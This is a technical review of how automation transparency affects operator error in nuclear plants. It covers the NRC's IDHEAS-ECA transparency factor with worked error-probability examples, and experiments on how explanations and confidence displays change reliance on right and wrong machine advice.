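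The awareness measure asked operators to rate the importance of various plant readings. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Good general knowledge of the plant would also raise the score. Operators filled in the questionnaire after the scenario, when they may already have worked out what had gone wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning defend the measure by saying that it responded to differences between scenarios and worked well in another Halden experiment. That shows it measures something, but a takeover depends on knowing the state of the plant at the moment the automation fails, which the questionnaire did not cover.

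The operators' ratings are harder to judge. Wickens and colleagues are right that a statistically reliable complaint from licensed crews deserves attention, particularly because the questions addressed the exact problem in dispute. But ratings and performance also diverged in the opposite direction at Halden in 2009, when crews liked the agent displays but performed no better overall. Anyone who discounts either the 2009 praise or the 2002 complaints should be cautious about the other. A plausible reading is that crews with more automation had to work around the procedure system and succeeded, but with extra effort that the task score did not measure. With less time or a second fault, that effort might have affected their performance.

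The critics are right about the small number of crews. All of the scenarios involved a stuck relief valve, so the crews must have partly expected it after the first one, which would further shrink any difference between the conditions. Larger experiments are hard to arrange, and the NRC acknowledges that systematic experiments with real operators in full, dynamic scenarios are difficult in the nuclear field. Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their conclusion. They see no reason to dismiss a null result as uninformative, and suspect that the effect is trivially small outside the laboratory. A Bayesian analysis of the same data could help, because it can distinguish evidence that an effect is absent from a lack of evidence that it exists.

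Wickens and colleagues also point to aviation, where accident and incident reports often list lost awareness and similar problems as potential causes. These reports show that trained professionals can fail at a takeover, but not how often, because nobody files a report on the many flights where the autopilot disconnects and the pilot takes over without trouble.

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that anybody can rank real work by its degree of automation. In a 1998 experiment, two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six realistic scenarios as high or low in automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm the classification by counting how many controllers, protections and programs were active in each scenario and for how long, and how much the operators did by hand. None of the many formulas they tried reproduced the experts' classification, and almost any ranking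 was possible depending on the formula. Several airlines had the same difficulty, according to a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration that Jamieson and Skraaning quote. They gave up rigid levels of automation because pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't fit a fixed order.

Studies of complex workplaces outside the nuclear industry have not settled the question. In one such workplace, Balfe and colleagues (*Impact of Automation*) found that operators reported less workload with more automation, even during disruptions, and that performance varied least between operators at the highest level of automation. That consistency would be useful in a risk model, but a disruption is not the same as an automation failure, so the result bears mainly on the part of the lumberjack idea about routine operation.

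An HRA analyst therefore has no good basis for penalising every highly automated plant, or for assuming that licensed operators are unaffected. The details of the specific takeover are a better guide. A crew that has to finish a half-completed automatic sequence within minutes faces the first two tasks of the timeline in full, whatever researchers conclude about average effects.

### When the display competes for attention

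This leaves open whether transparency helps during a handoff of control. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) studied such handoffs at the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory and found that the transparent display made them worse.

One study used adaptive automation, which O'Hara and Higgins (2020) define in a letter for the NRC as automation whose degree changes in real time in response to conditions such as poor task performance. Twenty-four Army aviators, averaging about 2,600 flight hours, each completed four sessions on a simple computer simulation of cockpit work. They had to press a button within five seconds when a light came on, retune a radio when they heard their call sign, keep a drifting circle on a target and hold two fuel tanks near a set level. When a workload model predicted that they would have too much or too little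 to do, the system could take over one of the tasks or give it back.

Each session combined one of two displays with one of two kinds of handoff. The transparent display showed the automation's state and the reasons for its actions, and the opaque one showed much less. In a voluntary handoff, the system suggested automating a task and the pilot decided whether to accept. In a forced handoff, the system took over the task without giving the pilot a choice.

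The transparent display raised pilots' workload, with an effect size of 0.35 on the same kind of scale as before, and made them less efficient at multitasking. Vogl and colleagues had expected it to lower workload and improve situation awareness, but pilots understood and predicted the situation better with the opaque display (0.29). Transparency alone did not increase trust. The kind of handoff had the largest effect. When pilots had agreed to a transition, they kept a much better understanding of the situation across it (0.58) and trusted the automation more. The best combination overall was an opaque display with voluntary handoffs, and the worst was a transparent display with forced ones. Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays by default, with more detail on demand or in selected phases of flight.

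The time scale might explain the result, but inexperience can't, because the pilots were professionals. A pilot who spends ten seconds reading why the automation acted can miss two lights in a row. For the pump crew, ten seconds is about half of one percent of the half hour they have, and a list of completed steps could save them several minutes. Transparency could well be a burden for the pilots and worth having for the pump crew.

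The handoffs also differed from a takeover after a failure. Pilots chose whether to give a task to the automation, and those who declined the suggestion continued work they were already doing. Nobody had to work out what a failed system had left unfinished. The result is best read as evidence about the drawbacks of an extra panel during fast work, and it agrees with the suspicion that the separate agent displays at Halden distracted the crews. The benefit of voluntary handoffs also fits the Halden operators' request for more control over the agent.

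The programme of the American Nuclear Society's June 2025 conference, *Nuclear Plant Instrumentation and Control & Human-Machine Interface Technology (NPIC&HMIT 2025)*, lists an experiment on interface quality as a performance-shaping factor by Tae Ryoun Kim and Jonghyun Kim of KAIST, a South Korean university. It concerns a highly automated plant with several reactor modules, where the operators are mostly passive.

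## The transparency factor in the IDHEAS method

NRC analysts can enter such conditions in a risk model through the transparency factor in IDHEAS-ECA. The factor comes from the parent method, which the NRC published in 2021 as *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)*. IDHEAS-ECA keeps all twenty IDHEAS-G factors but merges attributes that have similar effects.

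The NRC defines the transparency factor as the effect on human performance of the design logic of a plant's systems and their instrumentation and control (the sensors, controllers and software that measure and run the equipment). People who can't see how a system operates, or are unclear about how it depends on other systems, may make errors in unusual situations because they don't understand the system.

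The IDHEAS transparency factor is narrower than what human factors researchers call automation transparency. In the level controller example, it would cover the controller's reasons and limits. A hard-to-read valve position would come under the human-system interface factor, and a missing valve position would come under the factor for information availability and reliability.

### The four attributes

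An attribute is a specific defect that the analyst marks as present or absent. Each attribute has a weight for every kind of mental failure it affects. A weight of 2 doubles the probability of that failure, and a dash means the attribute doesn't apply to that failure. The weights below are the NRC's, and the examples are invented.

| Code | Attribute | Plant example | Detection | Understanding | Decision | Action |
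|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIC1 | The system does not behave as intended under special conditions | At low power, the level controller overfills the steam generator after a small change in flow | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| SIC2 | The system does not reset as intended | The standby pump's program stays at its last step after a run and will not start again | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 10 |
| SIC3 | The system is too complex or opaque for people to predict its behaviour | Three interlocks and a limitation act on one valve, and the crew can't tell which will move it next | – | 2 | – | – |
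| SIC4 | People can't see how the system fails | A frozen controller looks the same as one that is holding steady | – | 2 | – | – |

Under these weights, operators are twice as likely to misunderstand the situation if they can't predict a system or can't see how it fails, and ten times as likely to carry out an action wrongly if the system doesn't reset. But SIC1 and SIC2 each raise the chance of a missed cue by only 10 percent, and SIC3 and SIC4 leave it unchanged. The weights therefore fit poorly with the leak behind the level controller, where the crew's main difficulty was noticing that anything was wrong. An analyst has to account for that difficulty through other factors.

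SIC1 and SIC2 also describe what a system does rather than what personnel can see of it. Read literally, SIC2 applies whenever a system fails to reset, even if a large red message reports the failure. Since the factor is about transparency to personnel, an analyst could equally argue that a clear message removes the problem. Analysts who read the wording differently would get different probabilities for the same display.

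The analyst marks attribute SIC3 as either present or absent, so a display that makes a program somewhat easier to predict changes the estimate only if the analyst judges that SIC3 no longer applies. For some other factors, such as distraction, the NRC's software offers a scale from 1 to 10.

### The time part of the probability

The analyst first defines the human failure event and identifies its critical tasks, meaning those without which the action fails. The NRC advises starting with the whole event as one critical task and dividing it only if conditions differ between its parts. Two probabilities then make up the human error probability P:

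P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt).

Pc is the probability that the crew makes a mistake despite having enough time. Pt is the probability that the crew runs out of time despite working at a normal pace without complications. Combining them this way avoids double-counting cases where both would happen.

Pt is the chance that the time required exceeds the time available. If F is the cumulative distribution of the time required and f is the probability density of the time available, then

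Pt = ∫ [1 − F(t)] f(t) dt, for t from zero to infinity.

The time available starts when the crew acknowledges the cue for the action, so any delay in noticing shortens it.

The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory compared several distributions with recorded completion times for operator actions. The lognormal distribution, in which a few crews take much longer than the typical one, fitted best. The laboratory proposed a shape parameter of 0.28, meaning one crew in twenty takes more than about 1.6 times as long as the median crew. The NRC now recommends the lognormal for the time required, but cautions that 0.28 may be too optimistic for work outside the control room.

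In the takeover example from the previous section, the crew had eighteen minutes left and needed an average of fourteen with the ordinary display or eleven with the transparent one. Taking these averages as medians, and writing Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

Pt = 1 − Φ(ln(18/14)/0.28) ≈ 0.18 with the ordinary display, and

Pt = 1 − Φ(ln(18/11)/0.28) ≈ 0.039 with the transparent one.

The earlier estimates, which assumed a narrower spread and a normal distribution, were 8 percent and 0.7 percent.

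Treating the eighteen minutes as exact still makes the result too low, because the time available is uncertain too. In one of the NRC's examples, the median crew needs 20 minutes and the median time available is 30. Pt is 0.00013 if the 30 minutes are exact, 0.0029 if the time available follows a lognormal distribution, and 0.025 if it follows a Weibull distribution, another common choice. The assumption about the time available therefore changes Pt by a factor of nearly 200.

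### The cognitive part

For each critical task, the analyst selects the cognitive failure modes that apply. IDHEAS-ECA has five, each the failure of one mental function: detection, understanding, decisionmaking, action execution or coordination between teams.

Each mode has a base value, which depends on three of the twenty factors. These are scenario familiarity, information availability and reliability, and task complexity. The analyst looks up a probability for each and combines them:

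P_base = 1 − (1 − P_information)(1 − P_familiarity)(1 − P_complexity).

If none of the three presents a difficulty, the base value is 0.0001 for detection and action execution, and 0.001 for the other modes. The NRC assumes these are the lowest error probabilities a crew can achieve with supervision and peer checking.

The other seventeen factors, including transparency, modify the base value through their weights:

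P_mode = P_base × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + … + (wₙ − 1)] / Re.

The formula starts at 1 and adds the amount by which each weight exceeds 1. Weights of 2 and 10 therefore combine to 11, whereas multiplying them would give 20.

Re is the recovery factor, which allows for the chance that the crew discovers its mistake and corrects it. It is 1 by default, and a value of 2 would halve the probability. The NRC gives no standard values because so much depends on the situation, but it sets four conditions for using the factor:

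- The crew can still go back and perform the failed task correctly.
- A cue reveals the mistake.
- At least one crew member is responsible for watching for that cue.
- The cue comes early enough to leave time for the correction.

The base values and weights come from data on people who checked their own work or had colleagues check it. An analyst who sets Re above 1 because a second operator is watching may therefore count the same benefit twice.

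The last step combines the modes into a probability for the critical task, and the critical tasks into Pc. Both use the same rule:

P_combined = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − Pₙ).

### A program that has not reset

Suppose that the plant's normal water supply failed briefly this morning. The standby pump started automatically, ran until the supply returned and then stopped. Its program should have reset itself for the next demand, but it stayed at its last step. In the afternoon the supply fails again and the program does nothing. The crew has to notice that it has not reset, reset it by hand and start the pump. They have thirty minutes, and the median crew needs fifteen, which gives

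Pt = 1 − Φ(ln(30/15)/0.28) ≈ 0.0067.

The whole action can be treated as one critical task. Four failure modes apply, because the crew has to see the program's status, understand that this status is why no pump is running, decide to intervene and carry out the reset. The failure mode for coordination between teams doesn't apply because all the work takes place in the control room.

The crew has trained for this scenario but rarely meets it. For that degree of familiarity, the NRC's base values are 0.001 for detection and action, and 0.01 for understanding and decisionmaking. This example assumes that information and task complexity present no difficulty and that the analyst gives no credit for recovery.

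The table compares three versions of the program. In one, a clear message shows that the program has not reset, and the analyst selects no transparency attribute. In another, the analyst selects SIC2. In the worst version, a stuck program also looks the same as one waiting for a start signal, so the analyst selects both SIC2 and SIC4, and the weight for understanding is 1 + 0.1 + 1 = 2.1.

| Probability | No attribute | SIC2 | SIC2 and SIC4 |
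|---|---|---|---|
| Failure of detection | 0.001 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| Failure of understanding | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| Failure of decisionmaking | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Failure of action execution | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Cognitive part, Pc | 0.022 | 0.033 | 0.043 |
| Time part, Pt | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| Human error probability, P | 0.028 | 0.039 | 0.049 |

Two transparency problems together raise the human error probability by about three-quarters. Even if all four attributes applied, Pc would reach only 0.054, about two and a half times its value with none of them. The multiplier of 5 invented earlier for the standby pump's uninformative display is larger than this factor could produce for this crew.

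The values in the column without attributes also depend on how the analyst interprets SIC2. If SIC2 applies to every failed reset, no matter how clear the message is, the crew with the best display starts at 0.039.

Although the event is about noticing a failed reset, the probability of failing to detect it hardly changes. A missing cue has a much larger effect because it changes the base value. If no alarm or instruction points the crew to the program's status, so that they have to search for it, the task complexity factor gives detection a probability of 0.05. The new base value is

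1 − (1 − 0.001)(1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.051.

Pc then rises to 0.071 with no transparency attributes, compared with 0.043 for a crew that has a clear cue but an opaque program. On these numbers, a plant owner who wants a lower estimate should add the alarm before explaining the program's logic.

### Counting each defect once

Three factors in IDHEAS-ECA could describe a poor display of automation. The transparency factor covers the logic of the system behind the display, and the interface factor covers how well displays and controls present information and accept commands. The information factor covers whether the crew can get the information it needs, in time and in a reliable form. Defects under all three factors could affect the reset example.

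| Defect | Factor | Published effect |
|---|---|---|
| The crew can't predict when the program will reset | Transparency | Understanding × 2 |
| The reset light is hard to pick out among many others | Interface | Detection × 3 |
| The program resets automatically without a clear indication | Interface | Action × 10 |
| It is unclear whether the crew or the program should do the reset | Interface | Action × 9 |
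| A key reading about the program is missing | Information | Base value of 0.2 for understanding and decisionmaking |
| The light shows "ready" although the program is stuck | Information | Base value of 0.3 for understanding and decisionmaking |

The NRC puts an unclear division of work between people and automation under the interface factor, so an analyst who looks only at the transparency factor would miss it. This placement is surprising because responsibility was the first item in the earlier list of what a seeing-into display can disclose about the level controller.

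To prevent double counting, the NRC tells analysts to assess the three base factors first. They should then leave out any other attribute that a base factor already represents. In the leak example, the controller keeps the water level steady and so masks the leak. Suppose again that the crew has trained for this but rarely meets it, so that the base value for understanding is 0.01. An analyst who selects SIC3 gets

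0.01 × 2 = 0.02.

One who treats the leak as masked key information gets

1 − (1 − 0.01)(1 − 0.2) ≈ 0.21.

Selecting both gives 0.42. The NRC's rule points to 0.21, but applying it requires judgement. Because the valve position is available on another screen, an analyst could argue that the information is merely not readily accessible, for which the NRC's value is 0.005, and the result would then be 0.015. The choice of label can change the result far more than the weight of 2 for an unpredictable system.

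The rule doesn't resolve overlaps between two factors that both modify the base value. SIC2 and the interface attribute for automatic resetting without a clear indication each have a weight of 10 for action. If one confusing reset leads an analyst to select both, the combined weight is 19. To choose between them, an analyst can imagine that designers redraw the display without adding any information about the program's logic. The problem belongs to the interface if the new display would fix it, and to transparency if the crew still couldn't predict what the program will do.

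Training also overlaps with transparency. Operators may not know how a system fails because its design hides this or because nobody taught them. SIC4 doubles the probability of misunderstanding, while the training factor multiplies it by 15 if poor training on failure modes leads a crew to stop collecting data too early. The two weights are not strictly comparable because the training attribute describes a more specific mistake, but an analyst who attributes the error to training will still get a much higher probability than one who attributes it to design.

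### Why good transparency earns no multiplier

None of the weights in the NRC's tables is below 1. The NRC defines every attribute as a condition that makes errors more likely, and the best state of any factor is "no impact". The owner of the hypothetical plant could therefore cite a new display to justify removing a penalty, but not to justify a multiplier of 0.5. The same limit would apply to a display that explains machine-learning advice.

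The NRC supplies a worksheet with suggested wording for each factor. For actions in the main control room, the suggested entry for transparency is "no impact" because systems "should be transparent to the operators due to their training". An analyst who accepts this wording applies no transparency penalty to either the old display or the new one, so replacing the display can't lower the estimate through this factor.

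The default is reasonable for an interlock that operators have worked with for years, but weak for automation in new reactors, where nobody has that experience. It also treats training as proof of transparency, but a crew can learn how a program normally runs without learning how it fails. The worksheet wording is only a suggestion. The NRC expects analysts to justify leaving out an attribute unless the reason is obvious, and to check how much the risk would change if they included it.

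Unlike IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC's older and simpler SPAR-H method can lower an estimate below its base value when the interface is good. Its factor for ergonomics and the human-machine interface has a multiplier of 0.5 for good design, 1 for nominal design, 10 for poor design and 50 for missing or misleading indications. The base value for diagnosis is 0.01, so a good interface lowers the estimate to 0.005 and a poor one raises it to 0.1. Replacing a poor interface with a good one can cut the estimate by a factor of 20. In IDHEAS-ECA, removing both SIC3 and SIC4 cuts the probability of misunderstanding by a factor of 3, to the base value.

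IDHEAS-ECA does not lower its error estimate for a good display, which makes sense if the base value already assumes good conditions. Its lowest values are meant to represent the best that a supervised crew can do, so a further reduction would count the same advantage twice. In SPAR-H, "nominal" describes an adequate interface, which leaves room for a better one. In practice, however, an owner can easily call a display good, and the SPAR-H analyst then has to decide whether it is good enough to halve the estimated number of errors.

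At Halden, making interlocks and controllers visible appeared to be beneficial. An analyst using IDHEAS-ECA could represent this benefit only by penalising the ordinary display, even though that display may meet every design rule.

Good transparency can still lower an IDHEAS-ECA estimate in other ways. The NRC allows favourable conditions to weaken or remove attributes of other factors. For example, a display that sorts out conflicting symptoms may reduce task complexity, which would lower a base value. A display can also reveal a mistake early enough for the crew to correct it, which would support a higher recovery factor. In the version of the reset example with no alarm and both SIC2 and SIC4, a later cue that justified an Re of 2 for detection would lower Pc from 0.095 to 0.068.

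The largest reduction comes from the time part. In the takeover example, the transparent display saved three minutes and lowered Pt from 0.18 to 0.039, a much larger drop than the one from removing the transparency attributes in the reset example. The NRC lists the visibility of information among the conditions that can change the time required, so the rules allow the owner to claim that a transparent display saves time. The owner would need to support that claim with response times from crews who used both displays, including the slow crews.

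Operators' approval of a display, such as the Halden crews' approval of their agent displays, would not change the estimate. The factors represent comfort or discomfort only when it is strong enough to change how often people make errors.

### Where the weights come from

A weight is a ratio of two error rates:

w = error rate with the defect / error rate without it.

If people misread a system's state in 4 percent of trials when its logic is hidden and in 2 percent when it is visible, the weight is 2. Ideally, researchers would measure both rates with licensed crews and vary only whether the logic is visible.

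The NRC's draft research letter *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, gathers evidence from a large literature review into 27 tables. Each of the twenty factors has its own table, and the ninth table covers transparency. The remaining seven cover topics including the lowest error probabilities, interactions between factors and recovery. The sources include nuclear operations and simulators, operations in other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgement.

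For IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC used the data available in July 2019. Its staff gave the most importance to systematic operating data from nuclear plants and the least to laboratory experiments with students. Where they had good data, they used it to anchor a weight and used the other data to adjust for uncertainty. Where they had only a few results that combined the effects of several factors, they estimated a range for the weight and took its middle. They acknowledge that, because data were scarce, they also had to rely on interpolation, reasoning and engineering judgement.

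The staff had no error rates for many attributes. For these, they entered a placeholder of 1.1 if the literature contained only qualitative evidence of harm, and 1.2 if researchers had measured some harm to performance but in a form that the staff couldn't convert into error rates.

Seven of the ten weights for the transparency factor's four attributes are placeholders, set at 1.1. These are all four weights for SIC1 and the weights for detection, understanding and decisionmaking under SIC2. Only the other three weights could represent measured error rates. They are 10 for action under SIC2, and 2 for understanding under both SIC3 and SIC4.

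In the table for the reset example, the probability of detection failure rises from 0.001 to 0.0011. The NRC had no number for the effect of opaque automation on detection and entered a small one, so the small increase isn't evidence that the effect is small. If a failed reset doubled the probability of failure in detection, understanding and decisionmaking, Pc with SIC2 alone would be 0.051 instead of 0.033. An analyst could reasonably run this as a sensitivity test wherever the event matters to the plant's risk.

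The three larger weights also need caution. The NRC prints each as a single value with no range and describes probability distributions for the weights as future work. An analyst can't tell from the number 2 whether the data behind it came from licensed operators, pilots or students, although Xing and colleagues include a separate table for such evidence. The two weights of 10 for resetting, one under transparency and one under the interface, might come from the same data. If so, selecting both would count both the evidence and the defect twice.

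The NRC plans to improve the numbers through Bayesian updating, in which analysts start with a distribution of plausible values and revise it as data arrive. For a placeholder weight, experts would supply the starting distribution. This would suit the transparency factor, because a few dozen simulator runs could shift its weight, for which there are no error rates, and the width of the distribution would show how uncertain the weight remained.

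### How the effects combine

The formula for combining weights is a separate assumption that the data behind each weight can't confirm. Adding the excess over 1 implies that a second defect does the same amount of extra harm whether or not the first is present. Multiplying would imply that defects make one another worse. For example, an operator with an hour to study an opaque program may work it out, but one who is also under time pressure may be unable to. Adding the two weights would then understate their combined effect.

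Whether weights are added or multiplied has a limited effect within the transparency factor. Addition here means summing the amounts by which the weights exceed 1, then adding 1. If all four attributes apply, the combined weight for understanding is 3.2 by addition and 4.8 by multiplication. The difference is much greater for large weights. Two defects that each have a weight of 10 for action combine to 19 by addition and 100 by multiplication.

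Addition doesn't guarantee a valid probability either. A badly misleading display sets the base value for understanding at 0.3, and a procedure that doesn't match the situation has a weight of 17. The formula then yields 5.1, although a probability can't exceed 1. An analyst would have to treat such a result as near-certain failure.

The NRC acknowledges that this part of the method is unfinished. In its account of the parent method, it lists validating the probability model and providing guidance on the combined effect of several factors among the areas that need further research. The risk analyst John Stetkar reviewed the 2020 version of IDHEAS-ECA in depth, and three others carried out a peer review before the NRC published the present version in 2022. Reviewers can find errors in the reasoning and gaps in the guidance, but finding out how two defects combine requires error rates from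 crews who face both at once.

Even a simple test of the formula would require many runs. Suppose crews fail an action once in a hundred runs with a good system, and two defects have weights of 2 and 10. When both defects are present, addition predicts 11 failures in a hundred runs and multiplication predicts 20. Even if researchers knew the other error rates exactly, they would need about 110 independent runs with both defects to have an 80 percent chance of telling the two predictions apart.

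## What explanations do to reliance on machine-learning advice

An advisory system makes a plant safer only if the crew follows its advice at the right times. Suppose the plant with the leaking feedwater line buys a machine-learning program that reads several hundred sensors and names the most probable fault. It displays "Leak after feedwater valve", and the operator has to decide whether to isolate the line. The vendor has added an explanation, which is information displayed with a model's output to show the user why the model produced it. In this case, it is a short ranking of sensor readings, with feedwater flow at the top.

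### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

An operator who isolates the line when there is no leak has followed wrong advice, and one who dismisses the message when there is a leak has rejected right advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, call these errors misuse and disuse, respectively.

An explanation can reduce one error while increasing the other. In the invented example below, operators receive 200 pieces of advice with each display, 160 right and 40 wrong.

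| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 160) | 136 | 152 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 40) | 16 | 24 |
| Agreement with the program | 76% | 88% |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 84% |

With the explanation, operators make more correct decisions overall, but they also follow 50% more wrong advice. Correct decisions increase overall only because the advice is right four times as often as it is wrong. If isolating a healthy line is much more dangerous than responding slowly to a leak, the new display may have made the plant less safe.

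Researchers separate the two effects with signal detection theory. Let H be the share of right advice that people accept, F the share of wrong advice that they accept, and z the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2.

d′ measures how well people tell right advice from wrong. c measures their general inclination to agree, and a lower value means more agreement. In the example, the explanation mostly makes operators more inclined to agree, since d′ rises only from 1.29 to 1.39 while c falls from −0.39 to −0.95.

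Agreement is therefore poor evidence that an explanation works, and so is speed. An operator may decide faster because the explanation makes the fault obvious, or because it looks so convincing that the operator skips the checks, and we can't tell which from decision time alone.

Trust ratings also predict behaviour only moderately well. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg measured trust and compliance in students who used a navigation aid. The correlation was 0.45 in their first experiment, and 0.59 and 0.67 in the two groups of their second. Squaring these values shows that between 20 and 45 percent of the variation in compliance was associated with trust. Even a perfect correlation would not show whether people relied on the advice appropriately, since a person can comply with wrong advice as readily as with right advice.

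### What nuclear prototypes show operators

Developers of diagnostic programs for nuclear plants have concentrated on model accuracy. In *Explainable AI Models for Enhancing Operator Reliability During Reactor Design-Based Accidents*, Najar and Wang (2026) trained several models to classify accidents from concentrations of radioactive substances. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, performed strongly and needed less computing time. Najar and Wang then used explanation methods to learn why the model misclassified some accidents, and checked the reasons against engineering principles.

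Despite the title, the results they summarise are about the model, not operators. They argue that operators need to understand the model's reasoning to trust it, but mention no test in which operators used the explanations. A crew also has a harder problem than the developers, because nobody has yet told the crew that the classification is wrong.

Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, start from what the operator has to decide. In an abnormal situation, that is usually which of many abnormal operating procedures to enter. Their interface, which they designed for a commercial plant's control system, puts several kinds of information on one screen:

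- The most probable diagnosis appears in a yellow panel. Selecting it reveals the alternatives, each with a confidence level.
- A diagram of the plant colours the systems that contributed most to the diagnosis red, orange or yellow.
- A table shows which entry conditions for the procedure the plant currently meets.
- A separate panel shows how much time remains before the reactor trips.
- A warning appears if the program finds a faulty signal.
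- The operator can open the current value and trend of any relevant reading.

The coloured diagram is a feature attribution, an explanation that assigns each input or group of inputs a share of the responsibility for the output. For the feedwater leak, it might colour the feedwater system red and the steam system yellow. Like a ranking of readings, it does not show how the model used the readings. A confidence value gives no reason for the advice, but it is still useful if it is well calibrated, meaning that advice shown with 70 percent confidence is right about 70 percent of the time.

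The table of entry conditions may be the most useful part because the operator can verify it without understanding the model. If the procedure for a leak requires feedwater flow to exceed steam flow, the operator can compare the two readings. The faulty-signal warning is harder to rely on. Cho and Lee associate every information element with an AI model, and the warning appears only when the program detects a fault. If no warning appears, the signals may be good or the program may have missed a bad one.

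Some programs could instead show a matched past case, for example "These readings resemble the feedwater leak of March 2019". Cho and Lee's design does not include this. Operators would probably find such a case easy to interpret and could ask how the two days differ. But the best match in the records may not closely resemble the current event, and a vivid old accident could persuade operators more than it should.

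Cho and Lee did not test any of this with operators. Their paper covers only the design of the interface, which they plan to connect to a plant simulator and evaluate with operators later. They also acknowledge that a diagnostic model may behave unpredictably in situations absent from its training data, perform badly when instruments are faulty, and lose accuracy when it moves from simulator data to a real plant. Wrong advice will therefore tend to come in unusual situations, when the crew most needs help.

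### Experiments that separate right advice from wrong

Evidence on how such displays affect reliance has to come from outside the nuclear industry. Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia has run several experiments in which students choose one of two uninhabited vehicles for a search mission. The students compare the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and chance of discovery, weighting each factor by its assigned importance, and adjust the figures for conditions such as rain. A program called the Recommender proposes a vehicle.

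The group usually compares two displays. The simpler one shows how the Recommender weighted the three criteria. The fuller one adds bar graphs of its calculation, with a symbol for every condition included. If the calculation left out the rain, the graph has no rain symbol, so a careful student can catch the error by comparing the graph with the map. The student's task is much like that of an operator who receives a diagnosis with an explanation, although the Recommender is not a machine-learning model.

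Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft used this task to compare the displays and also told some students the Recommender's confidence. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) added a condition in which students chose the display. In the second experiment by Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, students steered a simulated ship around another with advice from a program called Caskade, and half of them saw the program's confidence as a percentage.

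| Experiment | Students | Advice right | What researchers added | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft | 131 | 75% | Calculation | Accepted more often | No detectable change |
| Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft | 131 | 75% | Confidence | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, first experiment | 73 | 80% | Calculation | Accepted in 92% of cases, up from 88% | No detectable change |
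| Tatasciore and colleagues, second experiment | 88 | 80% | Calculation | Accepted more often | No detectable change |
| *Transparent systems, opaque results*, second experiment | 56 | 75% of turns | Confidence | Accepted in 76% of cases, against 75% without it | Accepted in 61% of cases, against 51%; not significant |

In all three comparisons, people who saw the calculation rejected right advice less often, but they did not follow wrong advice detectably less often. Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six experiments from the series and found the same pattern. With the fuller display, students discriminated better between right and wrong advice, decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the Recommender more. They discriminated better because they accepted more right advice, and they also became more inclined to agree.

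The 2024 experiment shows how indirect measures can mislead. Trust, speed, workload, usability and overall discrimination all improved with the fuller display, and a vendor could truthfully report all of these results, but the students were no better at rejecting wrong advice.

This may depend on the quality of the advice. In a related experiment, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) compared a more and a less reliable Recommender. The fuller display raised acceptance of right advice from 88 to 94 percent and had no overall effect on rejection of wrong advice. Among participants with the fuller display, those with the more reliable Recommender rejected less of its wrong advice. A plant would want a diagnostic program that is right far more often than those in these experiments, and operators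 might be even less inclined to check it.

The meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) reports better results for transparency, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg summarise it in two different ways. Their introduction gives a large benefit for accuracy, the figure mentioned earlier in connection with Halden. Their discussion gives a small to medium benefit for accuracy and a medium to large increase in compliance. Wickens co-wrote both papers, which makes the discrepancy odder. If the second summary is correct, transparency increases compliance more than accuracy, which would happen if people also accepted more of the wrong advice.

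### Confidence values and explanations on demand

In the 2024 experiment, the Recommender described itself as "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and the students learned beforehand that these meant 90 and 60 percent. When it described itself as only somewhat confident, the students rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, and they took longer to decide. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong did not detectably change.

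Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft had hoped that low confidence would prompt students to study the calculation more carefully. If it had, low confidence should have helped most with the fuller display, but it did not. The students seem to have treated it as a general reason for doubt.

They contrast this with a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots received advice about ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw up-to-date confidence values were less likely to follow wrong advice. But the low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25 percent of the time, so a pilot could do well by rejecting all of it. The Recommender's low-confidence advice was right 60 percent of the time, and a student who always rejected it would have made more errors than one who always followed it. Confidence values can be very helpful when low-confidence advice is usually wrong, but are of little help otherwise.

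Poor calibration probably made the confidence display less effective in the ship experiment. On the easiest problems, Caskade's advice was never wrong, yet it displayed only 75 to 80 percent confidence. On the hardest, it was wrong 41 percent of the time and displayed 65 to 69 percent confidence. Reliability therefore differed by about 40 percentage points, but displayed confidence differed by only roughly 10. The students complied less on hard problems with or without the display, perhaps because they had learned from the feedback after each trial where Caskade made mistakes.

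Tatasciore and colleagues tested whether letting people request an explanation would help, since they might study information more carefully if they had asked for it. They found no improvement in accuracy over either fixed display. Students opened the fuller display on only 41 percent of missions, although doing so carried no time penalty. They opened it more often for missions they had rated as difficult, but 12 of the 73 students in the first experiment and 21 of the 88 in the second never opened it. Higher stakes made no detectable difference. Students opened the display on 40 percent of high-risk missions, where an error would cost them more of their bonus, and on 37 percent of low-risk ones.

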